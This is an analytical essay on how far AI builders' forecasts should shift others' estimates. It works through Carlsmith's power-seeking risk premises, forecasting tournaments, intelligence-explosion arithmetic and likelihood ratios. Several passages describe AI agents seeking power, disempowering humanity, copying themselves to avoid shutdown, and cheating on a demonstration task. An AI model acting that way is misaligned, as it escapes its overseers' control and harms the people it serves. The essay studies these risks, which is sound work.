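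That confidence lasted less than three months. In November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had historically (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the increase. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from this, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast (compare $2^{0.8}\approx1.74$). That speed-up came five months earlier than in the scenario that had looked too fast in February. Even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

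A good forecaster should meet a surprise with a 4% probability about once in 25 forecasts, so this one need not discredit the model by itself, though the authors now ask where it went wrong. METR's estimate is also uncertain. At the low end of its range, the speed-up from AI would be only about $1.3^{0.8}\approx1.2$, a much smaller shock. The authors posted the update quickly and warned of possible modelling errors, which they thought were unlikely to change the main conclusions.

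The outside forecasters changed their predictions because of information from inside a frontier laboratory. People at Anthropic could see their own research speeding up before METR measured it. Nobody seems to have recorded what those employees were predicting in August, so we can't tell whether they would have predicted better than the outsiders. Sealed forecasts from employees would have been a very good test.

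### Does short-range accuracy say anything about the long range?

Builders have a clear advantage over generalists in forecasting their own systems a few months ahead. For the field as a whole over one to three years, forecasting contests don't show that builders do better, although people who followed AI closely were less surprised than general forecasters who suspected hype. Neither group has earned much trust on forecasts decades ahead, because builders have a poor long-range record and superforecasters, who earned that name on short-range questions, have none.

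In the 2022 tournament, the specialists predicted AI benchmark results more accurately than the superforecasters, but that doesn't show that they are also more accurate about extinction. The specialists' median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, while the superforecasters' was 0.38%. Astral Codex Ten quotes the tournament's report as finding little or no difference between the groups' forecasts of benchmark scores for 2030, so those scores can't settle their disagreement about extinction.

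When the organisers asked the superforecasters to assume that AGI would exist by 2070, their median estimate of extinction risk rose from 0.38% to 1%. So a superforecaster who now admits to badly underestimating AI progress could still think extinction very unlikely. Most of the disagreement was about what powerful AI would do, which a mathematics benchmark doesn't measure.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how 22 people looked for questions, with answers by 2030, that would most change their minds about the risk. Half were worried specialists and half were sceptics, mainly superforecasters. The worried group put the chance of an AI catastrophe that ends or permanently cripples humanity by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. They expected one of the best questions to narrow this gap of about twenty percentage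 points by only about one point. By these participants' own estimates, most of the disagreement about catastrophe would remain even if builders forecast the next few years better than everyone else.

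## Which parts of an AI risk question can engineering knowledge answer?

Whether AI will cause a catastrophe depends on what developers can build, what companies do with it and how governments respond. Someone who trains models may have good evidence about what developers can build but know no more than a careful reader about the rest. If that person gives a single probability of catastrophe, a listener can't tell how much of it comes from engineering knowledge.

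One approach is to split the question into steps, each of which assumes that the earlier ones have happened. The listener can then ask what kind of knowledge is relevant to each step and whether the builder has it. By multiplying the probabilities of the steps, the listener can also see how much the overall probability would change if the builder were completely right about the technical steps.

### Six steps to a catastrophe

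Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then working at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, split the question into six premises in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). All six are about events before 2070. He concentrated on AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they would gain from having power over people, and outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. The table calls these systems advanced agents.

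| Premise, assuming the earlier ones are true | Probability | Kind of question |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility: developers can build advanced agents at an affordable cost | 65% | Mainly technical |
| Incentives: there are strong reasons to build them | 80% | Mixed |
| Alignment difficulty: agents that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than agents that will, but still look attractive to use | 40% | Mainly technical |
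| Major failures: some agents in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Mainly social |
| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | Mainly social |
| Catastrophe: that loss drastically reduces how good the future could be | 95% | Ethical |

The probabilities are Carlsmith's, and their product is

$$0.65\times0.80\times0.40\times0.65\times0.40\times0.95\approx0.051,$$

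or about 5%. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%, but he gave only the new total.

The classification in the last column is open to argument. Feasibility is mainly about what training can achieve, although "affordable" also depends on investors and the supply of chips. Incentives count as mixed because they depend on both what the work requires and what customers want. Carlsmith's main doubt about incentives was technical. He thought collections of specialised programs might do the same jobs without any system that plans.

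The difficulty of alignment is close to builders' daily work. They train a system to score well on behaviour they can measure, without directly controlling its objectives, and they see how often this goes wrong and which tests catch it. But Carlsmith's premise also includes the claim that the flawed system looks attractive to use, and its attractiveness depends on customers, regulators and the threat of lawsuits.

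Carlsmith's argument also relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful to agents with many different goals. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the leading defences of this idea don't support a version strong enough for Carlsmith's argument. Testers can check whether current models grab resources they don't need, but a claim about all sufficiently capable planners goes well beyond those tests. It needs a general argument, which philosophers may be better at judging. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) treats misaligned goals and power-seeking as separate claims. A builder who has seen many models pick up the wrong goals has evidence for the first but not necessarily for the second.

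Whether AI agents will cause major failures is also partly a technical question, since they may be too limited to do so much damage. Most of Carlsmith's reasons for doubting that they will, however, were about people. He expected smaller accidents to serve as warnings, and he thought companies and governments would have strong reasons to prevent such expensive mistakes. But he worried that the least careful developers would go ahead anyway and put pressure on the rest.

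Disempowerment depends even more on how people respond, which historians and diplomats know more about than engineers do. A trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, would be terrible but far from the end of human control. Governments could respond by banning some systems or agreeing on international limits. Carlsmith mentioned that nuclear accidents contributed to a decline in the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States, and that people have refrained from human cloning largely for ethical reasons.

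The last premise is neither technical nor social. Someone could accept that machines will take over and still think they would create a good future. Carlsmith thought they probably wouldn't, though he said he hadn't considered the question very much.

### What if a builder settled the technical premises?

Suppose a builder proved that both mainly technical premises were true. Replacing their probabilities with 100% shows how much this would change Carlsmith's total.

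| Change to Carlsmith's probabilities | Total |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Feasibility certain | 8% |
| Alignment difficulty certain | 13% |
| Both certain | 20% |
| The other four premises certain, these two unchanged | 26% |
| Alignment difficulty reduced to 5%, the rest unchanged | 0.6% |

Even if both technical premises were known to be true, the total would be only about 20%. Whether the risk was closer to 5% or 60% would then depend on incentives, deployment, the public response and values. Someone who thinks the progress in AI agents since 2021 has settled the question of feasibility, but keeps Carlsmith's other estimates, should raise his 5% only to 8%, as the second row shows.

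The technical premises still matter, because they reduce the total about as much as the other four combined. Good news about them would change the total by a larger factor than bad news would. Proof that alignment is very hard would multiply Carlsmith's total by 2.5. If builders could show that there is only a 5% chance that it is very hard, the total would fall to an eighth, but to show that they would need the missing theory of how a system's goals carry over to new situations.

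Even then, other dangers would remain. Carlsmith treated his product as a lower limit for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI, because some could happen without all six premises being true. For example, researchers might build dangerous agents out of curiosity, without strong commercial incentives. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives the general rule. If $E$ is a permanent existential outcome and $C$ is one particular kind of AI disaster, then

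$$P(E)=P(E\cap C)+P(E\cap C^{c}),$$

where $C^{c}$ means that this disaster does not happen. The last term includes a gradual loss of human control without any sudden disaster. A builder's reassurance about one route therefore doesn't cover the others.

### Where forecasters disagreed with Carlsmith

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, put his own numbers into Carlsmith's argument before looking at the originals. His total was 3%, according to the Alignment Newsletter. That is close to Carlsmith's total, but it is weak evidence that builders agree with Carlsmith, because Shah is one person and specialises in safety.

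In a larger comparison, the forecasting organisation Good Judgment asked superforecasters to assess each premise. Carlsmith published the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The superforecasters were more pessimistic than he was about feasibility (80%), incentives (90%) and alignment difficulty (58%). They were much more optimistic about major failures (25%), disempowerment (5%) and whether disempowerment would be a catastrophe (40%).

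The probabilities for the first three premises, up to alignment difficulty, multiply to 42% for the superforecasters and 21% for Carlsmith. Those for the remaining three multiply to 0.5% for the superforecasters and 25% for him. If Carlsmith had used the superforecasters' numbers for the first three premises, his total would have doubled to about 10%. The superforecasters' lower overall estimate therefore came entirely from the later premises, where knowing how to train a model helps least.

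Carlsmith didn't change his estimate much in response, because he wasn't sure how far to trust the superforecasters on long-range questions and thought the last premise was largely a matter of philosophy and ethics. The same reasons would apply if builders gave low numbers for those premises.

### From automated research to an intelligence explosion

The argument for an intelligence explosion also combines several kinds of question. One version comes from Chan and colleagues, who include researchers from AI companies, the economist Anton Korinek and the philosopher Hilary Greaves. Their argument has roughly these steps.

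| Step | What a training engineer can contribute |
|---|---|
| AI takes over nearly all AI research | Direct evidence about which tasks agents finish and where people still step in |
| More research effort outweighs the growing difficulty of finding improvements | Records and test results, but the estimate also needs economics and statistics |
| Computing power for experiments does not hold progress back | Direct evidence about whether small trials predict large runs |
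| Long training runs do not hold progress back | Direct evidence about how long runs take and what can replace them |
| Faster AI progress transforms other fields | Some evidence about AI's abilities, little about laboratories, factories or regulation |
| Governments and companies fail to keep control | Evidence about technical safeguards, little about politics or war |

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about $10^{13}$ tokens a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a researcher a working day. If the models were as good as human experts at research, at the same running cost, OpenAI would have the equivalent of 20 million researchers. They say this estimate could be about ten times too high or too low. An engineer could improve it by measuring how many tokens real research tasks take.

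A large workforce doesn't guarantee acceleration. That depends on the returns to research effort, $r$, which Chan and colleagues derive from the equation

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}.$$

Here $A$ is the quality of the software and $E$ is the research effort. The exponent $\lambda$ measures how much extra effort helps, and $\beta$ measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. The assumption is that $E$ grows in proportion to $A$ once AI does all the research. The growth rate of $A$ is then proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$, so progress speeds up if $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$. The ratio $\lambda/\beta$ is $r$, which is why $r=1$ is the dividing line.

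Chan and colleagues use average estimates of 1.40 for $\lambda$ and 1.01 for $\beta$. With these values, each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by $2^{0.39}\approx1.31$, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. If one doubling takes 4.5 months, the next takes 3.4 months and the one after that takes 2.6.

By then, developers would have to double the quality of their software in less time than they need to train a new model from scratch, which can be three months or more for a major run. They might do it by improving an existing model through post-training, or by finding ways to shorten the main run. Chan and colleagues don't know how far either approach can go. An engineer who has tried both has useful evidence, although methods that work now might not keep working through several more doublings.

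Engineers also know whether a result from a small experiment usually holds at full scale. If it does, a company can test many ideas without using more and more chips. The answer may vary by company, so one engineer's experience may not settle this for the whole industry.

Experience at work is a poorer guide to $r$. Published estimates measure research effort by counting people who publish papers, a crude substitute for effort inside companies. In two of the three areas of AI research studied, the 90% range for $r$ includes values below 1, at which progress would slow down. The data also come from years when computing power grew quickly, so some gains credited to better software may have depended on more chips. Cunningham and colleagues have asked AI companies to publish how fast their methods improve and what share of technical advances AI produces. Engineers can help collect these figures,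 but someone still has to separate the effect of better ideas from that of more chips.

A builder could be right that AI will automate all AI research and still be wrong about what happens next. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues disagree because they think diminishing returns or a shortage of some other input could stop the acceleration. They also distinguish narrow abilities, such as making training more efficient, from broad abilities useful in the wider economy. AI could improve rapidly at the narrow ones while its effect on other industries grew more slowly.

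Judging whether an intelligence explosion would lead to a catastrophe requires still other knowledge. For example, AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines. But a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to each patient, so public health specialists are better placed than engineers to judge whether vaccination could keep up. Chan and colleagues also worry that a country might attack a rival to stop it from gaining a decisive lead. An engineer might know how large the technical lead was, but probably not how the rival's government would react.

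### Twenty-two people look for evidence that would change their minds

If disagreement about catastrophe were mainly technical, new evidence about AI systems should reduce it. The Forecasting Research Institute examined this in a 2023 project, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Over eight weeks, worried specialists and sceptics read, discussed the issues and made forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. By the end, both groups could summarise the other side's arguments well.

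Their estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 barely converged. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six worried participants lowered their estimates. Three of them cited a change in society's response rather than a discovery about how AI works: politicians and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

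One of the best questions Rosenberg and colleagues found was whether METR or a similar group would report by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. People who build and test AI are the right people to answer this. But for the median pair of a worried participant and a sceptic, Rosenberg's team calculated that learning the answer could be expected to narrow the gap between them, 22.7 percentage points, by only 1.2 points.

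This is an average over both possible answers, so one answer could have a larger effect. A small change in percentage points can also be a large proportional change for a sceptic. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a fairly informative question with a sceptic whose estimate would rise from 1% to about 3.4% after an alarming result, which more than triples it but still leaves it far below 20%.

The sceptics and the worried participants largely agreed that powerful AI was likely to arrive this century. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant areas, and the median worried participant gave 88%. But the groups disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

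The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were closer. The worried group gave a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life very bad, and the sceptics gave 30%. The sceptics expected most of the danger to come after 2100.

Builders may have evidence on some of the questions behind this difference, such as how soon AI will far surpass people in every important area and how often it will develop dangerous goals. The groups also disagreed about whether killing everyone would remain difficult and how well society would respond. These disagreements rested on different starting assumptions. The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group compared AI with the arrival of humans on new continents, where many large animals then died out. Training a neural network doesn't show which assumption is better.

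The project can't show what divides builders from everyone else, because Rosenberg and colleagues chose people who disagreed strongly and found the worried participants through Open Philanthropy's staff and the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common. Someone might also think of a more informative question than these participants did.

### What splitting a question can lose

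Splitting a question into steps can produce misleading answers. The best-known objection to doing so is Eliezer Yudkowsky's "multiple-stage fallacy", in which a long list of steps makes an event look too unlikely. *The multiple stage fallacy* uses the example of the statistician Nate Silver's forecast about Donald Trump's first campaign for president. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him a 50% chance at each, or about 1.6% overall. After Trump had passed four, his chance was still only 25% by Silver's method, while his chance on prediction markets was 74%.

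*Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) reports that Yudkowsky suspected Silver hadn't fully imagined a world in which Trump had already won the earlier stages. A candidate who has passed four difficult tests is probably stronger than he first appeared. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* adds that people who have learned to distrust very confident predictions are especially prone to this error, because they may avoid giving any step a 90% probability even when that is right.

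Small errors of this kind compound quickly. If each of Carlsmith's first five probabilities was ten percentage points too low, the correct total would be 12% instead of 5%. Carlsmith knew about the problem and tried a version with three premises, to which he gave 65%, 35% and 20%. The product was again about 5%. He admitted that this was a weak check because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. The superforecasters were less consistent. Their median answers for the six premises multiply to 0.2%, but their overall estimate was 1%.

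The wording of the question can also push the answer in the opposite direction. In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Eli Lifland objected that Carlsmith had listed the conditions for disaster. Lifland preferred to ask how humanity could reach a state in which disaster was extremely unlikely. If reaching that state requires five successes, each with an 80% chance given the earlier ones, the chance of safety is only 33%. Someone who tends to choose moderate probabilities will therefore get a low risk from Carlsmith's list and a high one from Lifland's.

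*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that listing many separate routes to disaster can exaggerate the danger in a similar way. If ten independent routes each have a 5% chance, the chance of at least one disaster is about 40%. If the true chance of each is 1%, it is less than 10%. A listener can guard against both errors by asking the same person to estimate the chances of disaster and of safety separately, then checking that the two add up to 100%.

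Some critics object that the steps affect one another. This doesn't invalidate the multiplication, which works for dependent events as long as each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. But it causes trouble when different experts answer different steps separately. Suppose there is an equal chance that AI companies will turn out to be careful or careless. Careful companies have a 10% chance of releasing a dangerous system and, if they do, a 10% chance of failing to contain it. For careless companies, both chances are 70%. An expert on releases who averages the two cases will say 40%, and so will an expert on containment. Multiplying their answers gives 16%, but the true risk is

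$$\frac{0.1\times0.1+0.7\times0.7}{2}=25\%.$$

A builder who has worked on several rushed launches may have seen managers shorten the safety tests and then play down the first signs of trouble. Having seen these failures occur together, that builder could reasonably give a higher overall risk than they would get by estimating each step separately. But an overall impression can also reflect mood or the opinions of friends. Carlsmith reported that his own central estimate varied between about 1% and 10%, partly with his mood, and that the people he talked to most about AI risk were unusually worried about it.

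It therefore helps to ask a builder for both an overall estimate and a probability for each step. If the overall estimate doesn't match the one calculated from the steps, the builder may be able to explain the difference by naming a missing route to disaster or a connection between two steps. Other people can then check that explanation and correct the calculation.

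## How much should a builder's opinion change someone else's estimate?

Someone who hears a builder's prediction usually has a rough estimate already. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, shows how far the prediction should move it. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, which are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times\frac{P(\text{builder says yes, if the claim is true})}{P(\text{builder says yes, if the claim is false})}.$$

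The fraction is the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the estimate unchanged, and a larger one raises it. Nobody seems to have measured these ratios for AI builders, so the inputs below are illustrative.

### A question about next year and a question about 2050

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that AI agents will be able to do some difficult programming job by next year, which means odds of 1 to 9. Suppose builders say yes to such questions in 80% of the cases that come true and in 20% of those that don't. The likelihood ratio for a yes is 80/20, or 4, so a builder's yes raises the odds to 4 to 9 and the estimate to about 31%. The ratio for a no is 20/80, or 1/4, so a no lowers the estimate to about 3%.

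For events decades away, builders might say yes to 60% of those that end up happening and 50% of those that don't. A yes is then only 1.2 times as likely for an event that will happen as for one that won't, so it should raise someone's estimate from 10% to about 12%. The change is small because these builders, despite predicting most of the events that happened, would also have predicted half of those that didn't.

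| Listener's starting estimate | After a ratio of 1.2 | After a ratio of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2% | 3.9% |
| 10% | 12% | 31% |
| 50% | 55% | 80% |

The special weight given to a builder's opinion can be expressed in the same way. If an outsider's opinion raises an estimate from 5% to 7%, it multiplies the odds by about 1.4. If a builder's opinion raises the estimate from 5% to 10%, it multiplies the odds by 2.1, so the builder's position accounts for an extra factor of about 1.5.

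The ratio also depends on what the listener already knows. A builder who predicts fast progress because of METR's published time horizons adds little for someone who has already taken them into account. Several builders may also be relying on the same evidence. Three independent opinions with a ratio of 1.2 each would raise an estimate from 10% to 16%, but if all three builders rely on the same chart, the estimate should rise only to close to 12%.

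Some testimony makes a listener less certain without moving the estimate much in either direction. Peter (2017), in *Do AI Experts Exist?*, reacted this way to the AI Impacts survey in which researchers expected machines to do all tasks about 75 years before they could do all jobs. He had been 90% confident that human-level AI would take between 10 and 300 years, and he widened the range to between 8 and 400. (He was counting years as a very fast simulated mind would experience them, so the calendar range was shorter.)

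### Why one quoted employee tells a listener so little

In a hypothetical laboratory with 1,000 employees, each employee has a 4% chance of speaking out in alarm if the danger is serious and a 2% chance if it isn't. The chance that at least one speaks out is above 99.99% in both cases, so the likelihood ratio is almost exactly 1. A journalist looking for a reassuring employee would be just as sure to find one. Learning that one employee is alarmed or reassuring should therefore leave a 10% estimate of serious danger at 10%, although that employee's reasons may still be worth hearing.

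A change in the opinion of the whole staff is more informative. Suppose the laboratory polls its staff anonymously twice a year, and the share expecting a catastrophe rises from 20% to 35%. If a rise like that happens in 45% of cases where the danger is real and 30% of cases where it isn't, the likelihood ratio is 1.5, and the listener's estimate rises from 10% to about 14%. People who joined because they were already worried would have said so in the earlier poll too, so their views don't account for the rise. Hiring and resignations between the polls could account for it, unless both polls survey the same people.

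A ratio of 1.5 can be reasonable even for many employees, because they don't form their opinions independently. Colleagues read the same internal reports, talk to one another and chose the same employer, so 100 of their opinions provide much less evidence than 100 independent ones. If the 100 opinions were independent, together they could produce a ratio above 1,000 and push the estimate to 99%.

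Companies' demonstrations go through a similar selection. Google claimed that AI agents had built an operating system. Kapoor, Narayanan and their co-authors criticized the claim, pointing out that the agents appeared to cheat in an earlier run and that Google then added safeguards and ran the task again. Google didn't say how many tries the successful run had taken. If a system succeeds one time in ten, a company that runs it 20 times has an 88% chance of getting at least one success to show.

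### Admissions, and observations that others can check

Suppose a listener sees a 10% chance that a company's system for monitoring its AI agents has a serious gap. An employee of a rival company might allege such a gap in 60% of cases where it exists and 40% where it doesn't, so the allegation raises the estimate only to 14%. Someone who built the monitoring system would be much more reluctant to admit to a gap. If that person does so in 30% of cases where the gap exists and 3% where it doesn't, the admission is ten times as likely when the gap is real, and it raises the estimate to 53%. A statement that people rarely make can therefore be strong evidence, provided they hardly ever make it when it is false.

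Builders' statements about extinction are harder to count as admissions, because both warnings and reassurance can serve their interests. But a specific observation can be convincing whatever the speaker's motives. A builder who names the model, the date and the test risks being caught if the claim is false, because other people can repeat the test.

Arvind Narayanan gives little weight to insiders' forecasts, but he agreed that records from inside AI companies could change his mind. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a 2025 conversation, he and Cotra discussed what outsiders might learn from the companies' internal logs and productivity trials. Cotra asked him to imagine records of AI systems working at the level of team leaders, making purchasing decisions and moving large sums. He said this would be "really strong evidence" and would substantially change his views. Anthropic's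 figure for how much of its research AI now does under light supervision is a small part of such a record, but it comes from the company itself.

### Four views of builders' authority

Writers who disagree about builders' authority rarely state a likelihood ratio, but their positions imply rough ones. The table compares Karnofsky's *AI Timelines* (2021), Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), and Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. The right-hand column is a translation, since none of these writers used its terms.

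| Writer | View of builders | Likelihood ratio this implies |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | They have part of the picture, but forecasting is a different activity | Somewhat above 1 |
| Yudkowsky | Most can't tell whether a breakthrough is two years or fifty years away | Close to 1, except inside the leading project near the end |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Nobody has special knowledge of extinction risk, though skill at predicting milestones is measurable | Above 1 for milestones with a good record, about 1 for extinction |
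| Aschenbrenner | A few hundred people, mostly in San Francisco and the laboratories, can see what is coming | High, even for large claims |

### Builders' dates for advanced AI

Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, argued that no field of experts studies when people will develop transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. The question draws on neuroscience, economic history, probability theory and curve-fitting as well as machine learning. He compared relying on AI researchers alone to asking solar or oil companies to forecast climate change. The comparison seems fair, because a solar engineer knows how quickly panels are getting cheaper, which matters to any forecast of emissions, but not how many coal plants governments will close.

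Yet Karnofsky's own forecast was close to the researchers'. He gave transformative AI a chance of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He read a survey of AI researchers as giving roughly 20%, 50% and 70% for the same years. He also cited an estimate of 8% by 2036 that used only basic facts, such as how long people had been trying to develop AI and how much they had invested. A listener who moved from that 8% to the researchers' 20% because of the survey would be multiplying the odds by about 2.9. Moving from 8% to 10% multiplies the odds by only about 1.3, which fits better with Karnofsky's low opinion of builders' authority, though he had other reasons for his number.

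*Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, a critical review, found his probabilities reasonable in light of the reports he cited. They also no longer look bold. Helen Toner, in the first post of her new Substack, recalls a 2016 article that used 8,500 words to defend a greater than 10% chance of advanced AI by 2036. People now predict earlier dates, but there is still no field of experts in forecasting AI. Karnofsky also thought it dangerous to wait for such a field to reach a consensus before acting, so his doubts about builders don't justify ignoring the question.

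Yudkowsky's more specific complaint was that builders judge how far away a breakthrough is by how hard their work feels today. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw one. Frontier engineers always work on problems that are difficult with current tools, so they can't judge from that difficulty whether better tools are about to arrive.

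This is an argument about likelihood ratios. If builders say "decades away" in 95% of cases where that is true and in 85% of cases where the breakthrough is close, hearing them say it should lower a 10% estimate of an early breakthrough only to 9%. We can't estimate the actual percentages from Wright and Fermi, because Yudkowsky picked them for having been wrong. We would also need cases in which someone said "fifty years" and was right, which he accepts exist.

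Yudkowsky describes a conference where a panel of well-known researchers had agreed that AGI was far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, two people answered cautiously, one of them naming a robot that could unload a dishwasher without breaking anything. Yudkowsky concluded that the panel's long-range confidence didn't come from any worked-out model of progress. A listener can test an optimistic builder in a similar way, by asking for the most impressive thing that will certainly happen within two years.

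His argument allows an exception for people at the leading project. By the last three months, Fermi knew how to build the reactor, while most other physicists probably still thought it was decades away. OpenAI's staff were in a similar position when they knew about o1 and the public didn't. Frontier researchers could therefore deserve a high ratio shortly before a breakthrough, but outsiders would have trouble telling them apart from colleagues who are merely confident.

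The same doubts apply to people who criticise builders. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a later forum post, Yudkowsky challenged Open Philanthropy over its past expectation that AI was probably more than 30 years away and had less than a 10% chance of ending in ruin. One commenter questioned whether his own record was better. In 2017 he made an even-odds bet that AI would kill everyone by January 2030, and in December 2022 he guessed that scaling up ChatGPT would not be enough to reach AGI.

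### Extinction estimates that have no track record

Narayanan and Kapoor say that "probabilities carry no authority by themselves", so a forecaster has to justify them. Insurers justify theirs with past accidents, but there are no past cases of AI causing extinction. Astronomers estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining a physical model with observations of thousands of small impacts, and nobody has a comparable model of AI. That leaves personal judgement, which a listener might trust if the forecaster had a good record.

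Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no forecasting record could be long enough to show whether someone estimates very small risks accurately. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a number below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to show with 95% confidence, using the Brier score, that the other is better. So a builder could predict benchmark results perfectly and still say 1% for a risk that is really one in a million, and no one could tell from the record.

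This is a strong reason not to treat skill at near-term forecasts as evidence of skill at estimating extinction risk. But not knowing a likelihood ratio is different from knowing that it is 1. If the ratio is between 0.9 and 1.5, a listener who starts at 10% should end up between 9% and 14%. That range may be good enough for a personal opinion. Narayanan and Kapoor object only to using such estimates in public policy, where governments owe people a justification for restricting what they do. A reader replied that the uncertainty should also make Narayanan and Kapoor less sure that restricting AI development would increase the risk.

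They would also trust trained forecasters over AI experts if they had to choose. They wrote that in 2024, before the published tournament results on AI benchmarks favoured the experts and weakened the case for always preferring the forecasters.

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) suggests separating the evidence for a catastrophe, the evidence against it and ignorance. In one of his examples, an expert gives a 20% chance of catastrophe and an analyst considers the expert 30% reliable. Multiplying the expert's probabilities by 30% gives 6% support for catastrophe and 24% support for no catastrophe, and the remaining 70% is ignorance. Under Bayes' rule, an unreliable statement moves the listener only slightly from their starting estimate. Lohn's method doesn't need a starting estimate, which helps when the listener has no good basis for one, but the analyst still has to guess the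 expert's reliability.

His method also shows why a single number from a builder can be hard to interpret. A builder could estimate 25% because they have substantial evidence, a quarter of which points to disaster, or because they have almost no evidence but think the little they have is three to one against disaster. Lohn recommends also asking how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

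### From a new ability to its effects

A builder may be right about what AI can do and still mislead a listener about its effects. In his conversation with Cotra, Narayanan predicted that the impact on the rest of the world would be gradual whatever happened inside AI companies. Kapoor and Narayanan made the same argument about jobs in May 2026, saying that companies first have to build products, reorganise work and deal with regulation. Narayanan also notes, in talk slides included in *AI as Normal Technology*, that tests of a model don't show whether products built on it are useful.

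A builder's prediction about the new programming ability changes an estimate of its economic effect by less than an estimate of the ability itself, because the ability also has to spread. In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander gives a 25% chance that AGI would spread through society in less than three years. Suppose the same 25% applies to the programming ability, and a builder's prediction raises an estimate of the chance that it arrives next year from 10% to 31%. The estimated chance that it both arrives next year and spreads within three more years then rises from 2.5% to about 7.7%. That is an increase of about 5 percentage points, compared with 21 for the ability alone.

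Kapoor and Narayanan accept that attackers can misuse AI without waiting for organisations to adopt it, and they think the danger depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability. Cotra similarly asked where AI might first have explosive consequences, which could happen long before it has replaced every worker. A builder's report that a model can break into well-protected systems is therefore more directly relevant to near-term danger than a report that it can do office work. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that gradual effects wouldn't make AI similar to earlier technologies.

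Near-term news also can't do much to settle the larger dispute. People who expect rapid transformation and people who expect gradual change predict similar things for the next few years, according to Kapoor and colleagues (2025) in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*. Both sides agree, for example, that existing benchmarks will probably be saturated by 2028. If one side had given that a 95% chance and the other 90%, saturation by 2028 would favour the first side by a ratio of only 1.06. Evidence that AI is running large parts of a company would better distinguish the two views, which is why Narayanan's answer to Cotra is useful.

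### What complete trust would require

A listener who simply adopts a builder's estimate is also assuming a likelihood ratio. For someone who starts at 10%, the required ratios are:

| Builder's estimate | Ratio needed to adopt it in full |
|---|---|
| 25% | 3 |
| 50% | 9 |
| 70% | 21 |
| 95% | 171 |

Builders' warnings would have a ratio of 21 if, for example, builders gave such a warning in 63% of the cases where disaster follows and 3% of the cases where it doesn't. Builders can reach high ratios on matters they observe directly, such as whether a training run has failed. Aschenbrenner's trust in a few hundred insiders is justified only if they reach similar ratios on claims about the world's future, and no forecasting record shows that they do.

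Someone with a well-researched estimate may have good reason to change it very little. A forecaster in *Broad Timelines* gives a 50% chance that AI research will be fully automated within five years, and says that deferring to other experts doesn't lengthen this timeline much. This small adjustment is sensible if the forecaster has already considered those experts' evidence, but less so if the experts have evidence the forecaster hasn't seen.

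### Two statements from one engineer

An engineer who trains coding agents at a frontier laboratory might say that within a year the agents will finish two-week programming jobs without help in more than half of attempts. The prediction is close to her daily work, and the outcome will be easy to check if her company publishes the tests. With the ratio of 4 used earlier, a listener who gave the prediction a 10% chance should raise that to about 31%. If she adds that an unreleased model already succeeds in 40% of attempts, and an outside tester confirms it, the estimate should rise much further.

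A prediction is more useful when its wording is precise. According to *The Chorus of Warnings*, Dario Amodei said in January 2026 that AI would replace "most software engineers' work" within six to twelve months. If AI wrote most of a company's code but engineers still spent their days deciding what to build and checking the results, people could disagree about whether he was right.

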